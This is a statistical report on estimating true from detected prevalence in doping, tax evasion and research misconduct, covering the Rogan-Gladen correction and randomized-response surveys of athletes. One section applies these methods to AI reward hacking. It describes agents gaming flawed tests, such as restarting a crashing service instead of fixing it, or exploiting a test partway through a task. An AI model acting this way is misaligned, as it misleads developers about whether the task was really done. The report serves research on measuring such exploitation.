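# Detected and true prevalence in doping, tax evasion and research misconduct, and what the methods offer for measuring hidden reward exploitation by AI

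## Detected rates, true rates and how they relate

People try to hide doping, tax evasion and research misconduct, so the number of cases that sports bodies, tax agencies and universities catch depends on both how common the violation is and how well the checks find it. In 2023 anti-doping laboratories analysed 288,865 samples and reported adverse findings in 0.80% of them, according to Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report* (WADA is the World Anti-Doping Agency). That rate could result from little doping and good tests or from widespread doping and poor tests. *The purpose and effectiveness of doping testing in sport* (2024) points out that telling these apart requires a separate estimate of how many athletes dope.

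Separate estimates are usually well above the official count. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018) reported past-year doping rates of 43.6% and 57.1%, based on anonymous surveys at two international competitions in 2011, though these figures are still disputed. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS, 2024) projected that taxpayers failed to pay $696 billion on time for 2022, of which it expected to receive about $90 billion later. Some scientists admit in surveys to fabricating data that no university ever investigated. But in *Charting the Scientific Landscape of Indirect Estimation Models in Doping Prevalence Research*, Petróczi, Sagoe and colleagues (2026) found survey estimates of doping ranging from 0 to 57.1%, and they warn against assuming that the higher ones must be closer to the truth.

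Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar problem. They train and grade AI systems with automatic scores, and a system can raise its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Researchers count the cases they notice but do not know how many they miss. Those who study doping, tax evasion and research misconduct have spent decades on methods for estimating how many cases go undetected.

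### From the detected rate to the prevalence

Prevalence is the share of a defined population that has a given property in a defined period, such as the share of a country's Olympic swimmers who used a banned substance last year. The detected rate is the share of checked cases in which the usual checks found a violation. A check's sensitivity and specificity connect the two. Sensitivity is the probability that the check flags a true violation, and specificity is the probability that it clears a case with no violation.

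To measure either property, researchers need ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which cases are really violations. Ground truth is scarce where people hide what they do, and even a thorough tax audit doesn't fully provide it. When the IRS adjusts for violations its examiners missed, its estimate of the tax that individuals underreport rises from $145 billion to $278 billion, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

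Every flag comes either from a true violation that the check caught or from an innocent case that it flagged by mistake. Adding the two gives an identity:

flagged rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can run this backwards. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, set out the algebra. Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms that contain prevalence gives prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity). Subtracting the last term from both sides and dividing leaves the Rogan–Gladen correction, which takes its name from a 1978 paper on screening for disease:

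prevalence = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the flags that the check would produce if everyone were innocent. Dividing by the denominator scales up the remainder to account for the violations that the check missed.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 tax returns contain a violation, and the tax office has a check with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 98%. The check flags 40 of the 100 violations and mistakenly flags 18 of the 900 honest returns. These 58 flags give a detected rate of 5.8%, a little over half the true rate of 10%. The correction gives (0.058 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.40 + 0.98 − 1), which is 0.038 ÷ 0.38, or 10%.

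With the same check and a rarer violation, the error runs the other way:

| True violations per 1,000 returns | Violations flagged | Honest returns flagged | Detected rate | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 18 | 5.8% | 69% |
| 50 | 20 | 19 | 3.9% | 51% |
| 10 | 4 | about 20 | 2.4% | 17% |
| 1 | 0.4 | about 20 | 2.0% | 2% |

When prevalence is below about 4.8%, most flagged returns are honest. Below about 3.2%, the detected rate exceeds the true rate. Epidemiologists call the share in the last column the positive predictive value. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (2012) gives its formula as prevalence × sensitivity, divided by the detected rate.

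Measuring very rare events requires nearly perfect specificity. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searched police reports of road crashes for pregnancy and fetal harm. It calculated that at a prevalence near one in a thousand, a check with 99.9% specificity produces about as many false flags as there are true cases, even if it misses nothing. The paper avoided this problem by applying the correction only within a subset of reports that a first search had picked out, where the apparent prevalence was about a thousand times higher.

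The correction also depends on accurate estimates of the test's sensitivity and specificity. Edwards and colleagues apply it to rapid HIV test results from 225 pregnant people in East Africa. Twelve tested positive, or 5.3%. With an estimated sensitivity of 94.1% and specificity of 96.9%, the corrected prevalence is 2.4%, less than half the raw figure. But its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the true value could plausibly lie between zero and nearly 10%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from a validation sample that included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

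Weak checks make this worse, because as a check gets closer to guessing, the formula's denominator shrinks towards zero and small errors in the inputs change the answer a lot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes this problem for AI models that grade other models' work. Some inputs give impossible answers. If the tax office in the example had flagged only 1% of returns and still assumed a specificity of 98%, the formula would give a prevalence of minus 2.6%. Chance aside, a check that wrongly flags 2% of honest returns cannot flag so few, so the office would have to drop its assumption about the specificity.

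In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model judged the conversations of AI agents that handle transactions (an agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps), and it caught about one kind of defect in five. If a judge that poor flags 10% of cases, the true prevalence is between 29% and 56%, depending on the assumed sensitivity and specificity. On one dataset the judge flagged nothing, and the formula cannot scale up a zero. Other judges flag too many cases. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, used the same formula to lower the rate from one such judge but kept the uncorrected figure as its main result.

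Hidden conduct adds a difficulty that HIV testing mostly lacks, because researchers measure sensitivity on violations they already know about, which somebody either caught or staged. A check probably finds a smaller share of the well-concealed violations, which matter most for the estimate. A sensitivity taken from the known cases is therefore probably too high, and the corrected prevalence too low.

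### Checks that follow suspicion

So far, the checked cases have represented the whole population. Most enforcement instead targets suspicious cases, because an auditor who wants to recover unpaid tax looks where tax is likely to be missing. Suppose the true rate of violations is 10%, and the tax office audits the 50 most suspicious of its 1,000 returns, makes no mistakes, and finds 30 violations. Its detected rate is 60% of the returns it audited, or 3% of all returns. The true rate can't be calculated from either figure, because nobody has checked the other 950 returns. The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't help, because it adjusts for errors in the audits and the auditors made none.

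The IRS keeps two kinds of audit separate for this reason. Its National Research Program audits a stratified random sample, which means it selects returns at random within each group of taxpayers, then weights each group to match its share of the national population. Its operational audits target taxpayers who probably owe money. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) explains that the IRS excludes operational audits when it estimates how much income individuals misreport. Unequal chances of selection don't bias the estimate as long as the agency knows them and every group has some chance of being selected. For example, the agency can audit high earners at ten times the rate of other taxpayers and give each of those audits a tenth of the weight.

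Anti-doping agencies also target their testing. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* (Davoren, Rulison and colleagues, 2024) describes how the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) ranks sports by risk, based on their physical demands, past violations, and the money and prestige at stake. Road cycling ranks high and golf ranks low. If testers follow such a ranking more closely from one year to the next, positive tests can rise while the number of athletes who dope stays the same. And because the ranking takes past violations into account, a sport in which testers have found few violations may continue to receive few tests.

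### Figures that count different things

Two rates can also differ when both are accurate, because they measure different things. The International Testing Agency (ITA), which runs anti-doping programmes for international federations, collected more than 44,400 samples from over 17,200 athletes in 2024, about 2.6 from each. If 100 of those athletes had tested positive once, the rate would be 0.2% of samples and 0.6% of athletes. Rates of positive tests and sanctions differ too, since not every positive test ends in a sanction. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) puts positive tests at about 1% a year and sanctioned violations, which include offences such as refusing to give a sample, at 0.6–0.7% of tested athletes.

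The period a rate covers matters as much as the unit it counts. A test finds a drug only while traces of it remain in the body, whereas a survey may cover the past year or a whole career. When Sagoe and colleagues pooled indirect surveys of competitive athletes from several sports, the estimated rates were 14.1% for doping in the past year and 22.6% for ever having doped. If an athlete uses a fast-clearing drug for four weeks of the year, a yearly survey should count that athlete, but a perfect test on a random day has only about a one in thirteen chance of detecting the drug.

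The definition of a violation can change the measured rate by a factor of three, even with the same survey answers. Davoren and colleagues surveyed 1,398 elite American athletes in 2020. Between 6.5% and 9.2% reported using something on the prohibited list in the previous year without a medical exemption, depending on how the researchers treated inconsistent answers. The most common item was cannabis in competition, at 4.2%. The rate fell to 2.9% when the researchers counted only categories that include substances or methods typically used to dope. USADA sanctioned 32 of the 3,229 athletes it tested in 2021, about 1%. The admitted rate is therefore up to about nine times the sanctioned rate under the broad definition, and about three times under the narrow one.

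The tax gap is the difference between tax legally owed and tax paid voluntarily and on time, and for 2022 it was about 15% of the tax owed. It includes honest mistakes as well as deliberate evasion, and $94 billion of it is tax that people reported on time but paid late. GAO's *TAX FRAUD* (2026) puts the annual loss from wilful fraud at $116–304 billion, or 2–6% of tax owed. That estimate also covers evasion in the shadow economy, which the IRS figures capture only in part, so subtracting it from the tax gap does not give the amount of honest error. Neither figure gives the share of taxpayers who cheat, because both measure money, and a few large evaders can cost the treasury as much as a million small ones.

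### Reward exploitation and what hides it

In training, an AI system receives a reward, a number that goes up when an automatic check or another AI model rates its work as good. Developers use similar scores to test finished systems. Reward exploitation, which most researchers call reward hacking, means scoring well through a flaw in the reward or the test instead of doing the intended task. Suppose an agent must repair a computer service that keeps crashing, and the test checks only whether the service is running. The agent will pass if it gets the service running for a while but leaves the fault in place. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairs like this, lists temporary recovery in place of a durable fix among its examples of exploits.

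Figures for reward exploitation by AI depend on the unit counted, as they do for doping. In *BenchShield* (2026), 314 of 456 agent runs (69%) contained reward hacking, and those runs contained 419 separate episodes. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test on long engineering tasks, counts an attempt even if the agent later undid it or a safeguard blocked it. *Incident-Arena* puts attempts, exploits and exploits that won the reward in separate tiers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends against pooling different kinds of result into one rate and says a sound report states its unit and its rule for deciding what was an exploit.

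Researchers can confirm an exploit when they have a better measure to compare with the score. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) ran AI-written code through a flawed test and a strict one, and confirmed an exploit only if the code contained one of three known tricks, passed the flawed test and failed the strict one. All three conditions were needed because a trick may never run, the solution may be correct anyway, and a strict test sometimes rejects honest code for unrelated reasons. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) instead plants flaws in a task so that software can determine with certainty whether an agent used them. This provides ground truth only for the planted flaws, not for any that nobody knew about.

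An exploit is hidden when the output convinces the human or automated evaluator and no answer key exists to contradict the score. A literature review with invented findings can read well, and a reviewer without time to repeat the search will pass it. Studying the finished product more closely may not be enough. In *BenchShield*, agents did legitimate work first and exploited the test partway through, so a check of the final answer missed the exploit. Reviewers can also read the transcript, the stored record of what the system wrote and did. This check has its own sensitivity, the share of exploits it catches, which reviewers cannot work out from the exploits they found.

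In that situation, the identity has three unknowns (prevalence, sensitivity and specificity) and one observed number, the flagged rate. People who study doping, tax evasion and research misconduct have tried to estimate the missing numbers, sometimes without using the usual checks at all. They survey people under a guarantee that no single answer can incriminate anyone, audit at random, model what auditors overlook, and go back to stored samples and leaked records. The questions for this report are how much trust these methods deserve in their own fields and which of them could show how often AI systems exploit their rewards undetected.

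## Randomized-response surveys of elite athletes

An athlete who admits to doping can face a ban of several years, so a survey that asks about it directly probably misses many dopers. In 1965 S. L. Warner published a survey design, called randomized response, meant to protect people who answer truthfully. It adds a random element so that researchers can't tell what any one answer means but can still estimate the rate for the whole group.

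In a doping survey of this kind, each athlete rolls a die that nobody else can see. The roll selects one of two opposite statements, which *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models* words as "I have used doping substances" and "I never have used doping substances". The athlete says only whether the selected statement is true. An answer of "true" may come from a doper who drew the first statement or from a clean athlete who drew the second. The researchers can't tell which, but they know how often the die selects each statement. If p is the chance of drawing the first one, then

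share answering "true" = p × prevalence + (1 − p) × (1 − prevalence)

and rearranging gives

prevalence = (share answering "true" + p − 1) ÷ (2p − 1)

Suppose 300 of 1,000 athletes have doped, and a roll of 1 to 4 selects the first statement, so p is two thirds. On average, 200 of the dopers and 233 of the 700 clean athletes will answer "true", which is 43.3% of the sample. From that share, the formula gives (0.433 + 0.667 − 1) ÷ 0.333, or 30%.

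This is the Rogan–Gladen correction again, with sensitivity and specificity both equal to p. Researchers have to estimate those two numbers for a urine test or a tax audit, but in Warner's design the die fixes them in advance, as long as respondents follow the instructions and tell the truth. Researchers choose how much protection to offer by choosing p. As p approaches one half, each answer reveals less about the person who gave it, but at exactly one half the denominator is zero and the survey provides no information about the group either.

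### The unrelated question model

Both of Warner's statements are about the sensitive topic, so some respondents may suspect a trick that lets the researchers work out their real status. To address this, Greenberg, Abul-Ela, Simmons and Horvitz proposed the unrelated question model in 1969. Each respondent answers either the sensitive question or a harmless one, chosen at random, and the researchers already know the rate of "yes" answers to the harmless question.

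The best-known use of this model in sport is the 2011 survey reported in *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*. Rolf Ulrich, a psychologist at the University of Tübingen, Harrison Pope, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, and seven colleagues surveyed athletes at the World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and at the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar. WADA contributed about $155,000. The Pan-Arab Games covered many sports, and the respondents there included footballers, wrestlers and 20 chess players.

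Staff with tablets approached athletes around the athletes' villages, especially in the cafeterias, and punched a hole in the identity tag of everyone they had asked so that nobody took part twice. In Daegu, 1,203 of the 1,290 athletes approached agreed to take part, but one record was lost to a machine error. In Doha, 965 of 1,030 agreed. The researchers did not ask for age, sex or nationality, because athletes might have feared that these details would identify them.

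Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, reprint the text of the screens. The tablet first asked the athlete to think of someone close to them whose date of birth they knew. If that person's birthday fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete was to answer Question A, and if it fell between the 11th and the 31st, Question B. Both questions then appeared on one screen:

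- Question A asked whether the person's birthday was in the first half of the year, January to June.
- Question B asked whether, at any time in the previous year, the athlete had "knowingly violated anti-doping regulations" through a banned substance or method.

Athletes used the same "yes" and "no" buttons for both questions, and an on-screen note reminded them that only they could know which one they were answering. The chosen person's birthday, rather than a die, determined which question each athlete answered. Athletes never told anyone whose birthday they had used, so neither the staff nor the tablet had any record of it.

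### From "yes" answers to a prevalence

The first ten days of each month make up about a third of the year, so about two thirds of athletes should land on the doping question. About half of the rest should answer "yes" to the harmless one. With p now standing for the chance of getting the doping question,

share answering "yes" = p × prevalence + (1 − p) × 0.5

prevalence = (share answering "yes" − (1 − p) × 0.5) ÷ p

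The result is easier to follow in numbers of athletes. In Daegu, about 550 of the 1,202 athletes answered "yes", or 45.8%. On average, a third of the 1,202, or 400.7, should have had the harmless question, and half of those, or 200.3, should have answered "yes" to it. That leaves 349.7 "yes" answers from the 801.3 athletes who had the doping question, and 349.7 ÷ 801.3 is 43.6%. (The researchers give p more exactly as 0.671, but their published results match a value of two thirds. The exact value would add a tenth of a percentage point.)

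The margin of error takes two steps. The share of "yes" answers varies by chance like any survey percentage, with a standard error equal to the square root of share × (1 − share) ÷ respondents. For 45.8% of 1,202 people, that is 1.44 percentage points. Subtracting a fixed number in the formula leaves this unchanged, but dividing by p makes it larger:

standard error of prevalence = √(share × (1 − share) ÷ respondents) ÷ p

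Dividing 1.44 by two thirds gives a standard error of 2.16 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 4.2 points, on either side of the estimate, which matches the published range of 39.4–47.9%.

Hiding the answers makes the estimate less precise. Direct questioning would have given the same precision with about 530 athletes instead of 1,202, if everyone had answered truthfully. Warner's original design would have been even less precise, with a standard error of about 4.3 points for the same sample and p. The interval accounts for chance in who took part and which question they drew, but not for athletes who ignored the instructions or lied.

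The protection is also partial, because an answer does not prove whether an athlete doped but does change the probability. If 43.6% of the athletes had doped, the probability that a particular athlete had doped would be 79% after a "yes" and 13% after a "no".

### Results at the two events

| | Doping, World Championships | Doping, Pan-Arab Games | Supplements, Pan-Arab Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes analysed | 1,202 | 965 | 965 |
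| Share answering "yes" | 45.8% | 54.7% | 63.4% |
| Estimated past-year use | 43.6% | 57.1% | 70.1% |
| 95% confidence interval | 39.4–47.9% | 52.4–61.8% | 65.6–74.7% |
| Estimate without the fastest 30% of answers | 31.4% | 49.1% | 63.3% |
| Athletes with a positive test at the event | 2 of 440 (0.5%) | 24 of 670 (3.6%) | – |

The second-last row matters because some athletes answered too quickly to have read the screen. They had to press "yes" twice to reach the questions, and the researchers suspected that some simply kept pressing it. The counts in the study's *Appendix* (2017) imply that about 97 of the 120 fastest athletes in Daegu answered "yes". Under the formula, that would mean 96% of them had doped. The result for the fastest tenth in Doha is almost the same. It seems much more likely that these athletes were pressing "yes" without reading than that nearly all of them, at both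 events, had doped.

When the researchers removed the fastest 30% of answers, the estimates fell to 31.4% for Daegu and 49.1% for Doha. Removing the fastest half lowered them a little further, to 29.9% and 45.2%. The researchers therefore concluded that at least 30% of the athletes in Daegu and 45% in Doha had doped in the past year, and the University of Tübingen's press release *Doping study* (2017) leads with those figures. They are easier to defend than the better-known 43.6% and 57.1%, although removing the fastest answers may also have excluded some dopers who read quickly.

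As a check on the method, athletes in Doha repeated the birthday procedure with a Question B about herbal, mineral or vitamin supplements. The estimate of supplement use was 70.1%, close to the 69% for men and 71% for women in an earlier meta-analysis of elite athletes. After trimming, it was 63–65%, still within or near the range of that earlier work. This is reasonable evidence that most athletes in Doha understood the instructions, but weaker evidence that dopers trusted the procedure, because athletes have little reason to hide supplement use.

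### Why positive tests are so much rarer

The survey estimates are far above the rates of positive tests at the same events. If the 440 athletes tested in Daegu doped as often as those surveyed, about 192 had doped in the past year. Two tested positive, so the tests detected about 1% of the dopers. If each athlete gave one sample, a past-year doper also had about a 1% chance of testing positive on a single sample. The trimmed estimate of 31.4% raises the figure only to 1.4%. The same calculation for Doha gives about 6%.

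The 1% does not measure the sensitivity of the laboratory test, because a test covers a much shorter period than the survey's 12 months. An athlete who used steroids in winter and stopped in time for August should answer "yes" to Question B and may well pass a perfect test. Even a perfect test would have caught only 1% of dopers if they had doped without regard to the testing calendar and the drugs were detectable for about four days of the year. In practice, athletes know when a championship takes place and can stop beforehand. A fairer measure of the testing system would be the share of past-year dopers who failed any test during that year, including unannounced tests at home.

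Even then the two would not match completely. The prohibited list contains hundreds of substances and methods, and Davoren and colleagues note that laboratories cannot effectively detect some of them. Blood profiles that track an athlete over time pick up some doping that a single sample misses, and an estimate based on them put blood doping in athletics at about 14%. Conversely, an athlete who takes a contaminated supplement can test positive and still truthfully deny having "knowingly" broken the rules.

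Both methods ranked the events in the same order, with more positive tests and more admitted doping in Doha than in Daegu. With only two events, this could easily be a coincidence.

Worldwide test results have changed little since then. WADA's release, reprinted by Athletics Africa, gives adverse findings in 0.77% of 256,770 samples for 2022, just below the 0.80% for 2023. National rates differ more. India had 260 adverse findings in 7,113 tests in 2024, or more than 3.6%, the highest rate among countries that conducted over 5,000 tests, according to WADA figures reported in National Herald's *India tops global doping violations list in WADA 2024 testing report*. That is about the same as the rate at the Pan-Arab Games. A low rate of positive tests is poor evidence of a clean sport. The rate in Daegu was below the recent world average, but the survey suggests that between three and five in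 every ten athletes there had doped.

### How the 2011 figures compare with other estimates

A German survey by Striegel, Ulrich and Simon is a cleaner test of whether the question format matters, because the researchers randomly assigned athletes to a direct question or to the unrelated question model. Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, who also published lower estimates for Daegu and Doha from a second survey design, report the results in *Hidden figures* (2022). Only 0.2% of the athletes admitted doping when asked directly, while the indirect method gave an estimate of 6.8%. Official tests of German athletes had a positive rate of 0.81%. That is higher than the rate of direct admission, so at least some of those asked directly must have lied, unless most of the positive tests came from unintended use.

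The same survey also asked about illegal drugs, and both question formats gave estimates of about 7%. If the indirect method only produced false "yes" answers, through confusion or carelessness, it should have inflated the drug estimate too. More likely, athletes were willing to admit to using illegal drugs but feared that admitting to doping could damage their careers. The result deserves some caution because estimates from a few hundred indirect answers are imprecise. With 480 respondents and the 2011 value of p, for example, the standard error would be almost three percentage points.

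Other German surveys found bigger gaps and higher rates. In an online survey from 2002, 7.8% of athletes admitted doping when asked directly, while the estimate from forced response, a design in which some people are randomly told to answer "yes" whatever the truth is, was 42.5%. The survey asked about athletes' whole careers, and its sample included competitive bodybuilders, whose estimated rate was 58%. The unrelated question model has also produced much lower rates, such as a past-year rate of 13% in a survey of 2,997 triathletes in Germany. Since the model clearly doesn't always produce rates above 40%, the high figures from 2011 must come from something about those athletes or how the survey was run. One possible explanation is that athletes tapped through the tablet's opening screens, which would not affect a paper questionnaire.

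In a 2020 survey, Davoren and colleagues asked elite American athletes directly about doping and estimated that 6.5–9.2% had doped in the past year. They chose direct questions because they wanted separate figures for 12 categories of substances and methods, and an indirect design would have needed a new random step for each. To encourage honesty, they had an outside organisation run the survey, did not ask athletes to name their sport, and put each doping question on its own screen so that the answer quickly disappeared. Of the 2,616 athletes invited, 53% gave usable answers.

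Direct answers also contain errors, which can make doping look more or less common than it is. Davoren and colleagues asked about three substances twice, first with a yes-or-no question and later by asking how often the athlete had used them. For anabolic agents such as steroids, 1.1% said "yes" the first time, but only 0.2% reported any use the second time, and only 0.1% did so both times. Some of these athletes may have admitted the truth once and then decided to hide it, while others may have answered "yes" by mistake. When the honest answer is "no" for nearly everyone, a few mistaken "yes" answers can make up a large part of the total, as false flags do when a violation is rare. Concealment lowers the total, and the researchers expect that some athletes hid their doping. The German experiment suggests that such concealment can be large, but its results can't be used to correct the figures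 for Americans ten years later.

The broadest comparison comes from Sagoe and colleagues, who pooled 55 estimates from 34 studies with 46,052 participants in June 2026. All the studies used randomized response or a related indirect design. The pooling gave more weight to the more precise estimates and separated competitive athletes from recreational ones, and studies of a single sport from studies of several:

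| | Doped in the past year (95% interval) | Ever doped (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive athletes, several sports | 14.1% (8.9–21.1%) | 22.6% (14.3–33.1%) |
| Competitive athletes, single sport | 12.7% (5.6–24.5%) | 12.7% (1.9–41.7%) |
| Recreational, several sports | 8.7% (6.0–12.2%) | 15.0% (7.1–27.2%) |
| Recreational, single sport | 15.5% (5.5–33.3%) | 15.4% (1.5–55.4%) |

The single-sport rows show how uncertain the pooled rates are. For recreational athletes in a single sport, the lifetime rate is slightly lower than the past-year rate. That would be impossible within one group, because everyone who doped in the past year has also doped at some time, but it can happen here because the two columns draw on different studies. The studies also define doping differently. About half used WADA's definition, and the others asked about steroids, prescription drugs or illicit drugs,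 for example. Some used a design that counts "cheaters", people who say "no" whatever the instructions are. Sagoe and colleagues had to guess how many of those people dope, and assumed half.

The 2011 estimates are still unusually high. Although the pool includes them, 43.6% is twice the upper end of the interval for competitive athletes in several sports, and the trimmed estimate of about 31% is also above it. Ulrich and colleagues argue that the gap is to be expected because most other surveys covered regional or national events, where athletes have less to gain from doping than at a world championship. They add that their figures do not show how common doping is today.

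The American survey counts somewhat against this explanation. Forty-five percent of its respondents had competed at the Olympics or Paralympics, and they reported doping no more often than those who had competed only at lower levels. But the respondents answered direct questions, came from one country and took part nine years later. A better test would compare international athletes with others using the same indirect method, but Sagoe and colleagues had too few studies to make that comparison.

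## Whether randomized-response estimates can be trusted

Differences between groups of athletes can't fully explain why doping estimates vary so much. Researchers ran two anonymous surveys at each of the events in Daegu and Doha, and both surveys described doping in the same words. In Daegu the same athletes answered both surveys in random order, and in Doha a tablet assigned each athlete to one or the other. One survey gave estimates of past-year doping of 43.6% in Daegu and 57.1% in Doha. The other, whose results Petróczi and colleagues published in 2022, gave estimates of 21.2% and 10.6%.

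### The single sample count

The second survey used the single sample count, a design that Andrea Petróczi of Kingston University and others had introduced in 2011. Respondents read a list of statements and report only how many of them are true. In Doha, four of the five statements were about the birthday of someone the athlete had in mind:

- It falls between July and December.
- It falls in an even-numbered month.
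- It falls in the first half of the month.
- It falls on an odd-numbered day.

The fifth statement was that the athlete had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. Each birthday statement had a one in two chance of being true, so clean athletes should have two true statements on average and dopers three. An athlete who reported five would be admitting to doping, so the tablet offered "0 or 5" as a single option, alongside 1, 2, 3 and 4.

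The combined "0 or 5" option also tests whether athletes followed the instructions. A clean athlete has a 1 in 16 chance of a count of zero, and a doper has a 1 in 16 chance of a count of five, so about 6.3% of athletes should choose this option however common doping is. In fact, 12.8% chose it in Daegu and 8.1% in Doha, which suggests that at least some athletes were counting incorrectly or not counting at all. Researchers call this instruction non-compliance, whether it comes from confusion, carelessness or self-protection.

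The counts were also too low. A group with no dopers should average 2, but with "0 or 5" treated as zero, the average was 1.80 in Daegu and 1.95 in Doha. In Daegu, 185 athletes reported three true statements, when about 301 should have done so even if nobody had doped. Ulrich and colleagues report that the original calculation method therefore gave doping rates below zero, and that Petróczi's team delayed publication to look for an explanation.

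### Two explanations for the low counts

Petróczi and colleagues concluded that many athletes had ignored the statements and picked a low number because it looked safe. They compared several patterns of non-compliance with the data and adopted one in which non-compliant athletes choose at random among "0 or 5", 1 and 2. This gave estimated doping rates of 21.2% in Daegu and 10.6% in Doha, with wide 95% confidence intervals (9.7–32.7% and 1.8–19.4%). The estimated non-compliance rates were 31.9% and 9.9%.

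The Doha data better matched a different pattern, in which non-compliant athletes chose at random among all five options. Under that pattern, the estimated doping rate would have been zero. The researchers rejected this result because a total absence of doping was unlikely. That was sensible, but it means their prior view of doping, rather than the survey data, determined which estimate they published.

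Ulrich and colleagues replied in 2023 that the method had failed on a question with a roughly known answer. It produced an estimate that 8.6% of athletes in Doha had used herbal, mineral or vitamin supplements in the past year, whereas earlier research on elite athletes suggests about 70%. Petróczi and colleagues had already noticed the problem and suggested that athletes might have misunderstood the question. They also checked 653 forms that athletes had filled in at doping tests. About 37% listed supplements taken in the previous few days alone, so the yearly figure must be far above 8.6%.

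The reply also offered another explanation for the low counts. Athletes had to keep a running total in their heads and then move to another screen to enter it, so they may have forgotten some of the true statements. In the model that Ulrich and colleagues built on this idea, athletes count each true birthday statement with a probability of 70–80%, depending on the survey. The estimates rise to 36.7% for Daegu and 39.9% for Doha:

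| | Safe-number model: estimate | Misfit | Forgetting model: estimate | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doping, Daegu | 21.2% | 20.6 | 36.7% | 35.0 |
| Doping, Doha | 10.6% | 15.5 | 39.9% | 6.3 |
| Supplements, Doha | 8.6% | 18.7 | 55.3% | 10.6 |

The misfit measures the distance between the counts a model predicts and the counts athletes gave, so lower is better. Petróczi's model fits Daegu better and the forgetting model fits Doha better, but neither fits well. With five answer options and two quantities to estimate, a correct model should have a misfit above 6 in only about one survey in 20, and all six values are above 6.

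Even an excellent fit would not settle the matter. Ulrich and colleagues calculated the answers that 1,000 imaginary athletes would give if 55% had doped and all of them forgot a quarter of the true birthday statements. They then fitted Petróczi's model to those answers:

| Count reported | 0 or 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary athletes, 55% doping | 80 | 249 | 350 | 241 | 81 |
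| Petróczi's model, 11.2% doping | 82 | 237 | 359 | 245 | 77 |

The two rows are almost identical, with a misfit of only 1.2, yet the model gives a doping rate of 11.2% instead of 55%. Doping raises the counts and forgetting lowers them. A group with many dopers who count badly can therefore give nearly the same answers as a group with few dopers, most of whom count well. Researchers can't tell the two groups apart from the survey data. They would need separate evidence of how people count, for example from a list of harmless statements to which they already know the answers.

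The forgetting model's doping rates cover only athletes who remembered to count the doping statement and were willing to do so. Ulrich and colleagues therefore treat the rates as minimums. They calculate that if athletes also left out a quarter of the true doping statements, the rates would be 48.9% and 53.2%. These are close to the first survey's results, but the quarter is an assumption. People may be less likely to forget that they doped than to forget a fact about a friend's birthday, and more likely to hide it.

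Both groups have a stake in the answer, because Petróczi helped invent the single sample count and Ulrich's group has long used the unrelated question model. In their 2026 review, Petróczi and colleagues found no case in which a fully independent team had re-analysed anyone's indirect survey data on doping.

A later study repeated the comparison with club-level athletes in the UK and added a third method, in which people report how many dopers they know. According to Petróczi and colleagues, R. A. James and others (2013) obtained four past-year doping rates from this one sample:

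- 3.9% from the number of people whom the athletes knew to be doping
- 12.8% from the single sample count
- 21.4% from the number of people whom the athletes suspected of doping
- 55.4% from the unrelated question model

The first and third figures describe the athletes' acquaintances, so they need not match the others. But the same people answered about themselves under both the single sample count and the unrelated question model, and one result was more than four times the other. For supplements said to boost hormones, the two methods gave similar rates, 62.6% and 59.4%. However, careless answers to the unrelated question model also produce rates near 50%, so this similarity offers limited reassurance.

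### How non-compliance changes the estimate

The formula for the unrelated question model shows why. It subtracts one sixth, the "yes" answers expected from the harmless question, and divides by two thirds, the chance of getting the doping question. If people press "yes" or "no" at random, half of them will answer "yes", and the formula gives (1/2 − 1/6) ÷ 2/3, or 50%. For a mixed sample, the estimate is the average of the results for each group, weighted by size. If c is the share of respondents who answer at random,

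estimate = (1 − c) × true rate + c × 50%

If a share c of the athletes assigned to the doping question avoid it by answering the birthday question instead, the effect is the same.

The same reasoning works for other habits. A group that always presses "yes" produces an estimate of (1 − 1/6) ÷ 2/3, or 125%, and a group that always presses "no" produces −25%. If 10% of a sample behaves in one of these ways, regardless of whether they have doped, the estimates become:

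| What the 10% do | True rate 1% | True rate 20% | True rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at random | 5.9% | 23.0% | 50.0% |
| Always answer "yes" | 13.4% | 30.5% | 57.5% |
| Always answer "no" | −1.6% | 15.5% | 42.5% |

Random answers distort estimates most when the behaviour is rare. If 5% of respondents answer at random, a true rate of 1% becomes about 3.5%, but a rate of 20% barely changes. To turn 20% into the 43.6% reported for Daegu, about 79% of athletes would have had to answer at random. If 31.9% had done so here, the share that Petróczi and colleagues classed as non-compliant in the other survey, a true rate of 21.2% would have become only 30.4%. Random answering pulls estimates towards 50% but never past it, so if fewer than half of the athletes in Doha had doped, it cannot explain the estimate there, which was above 50%.

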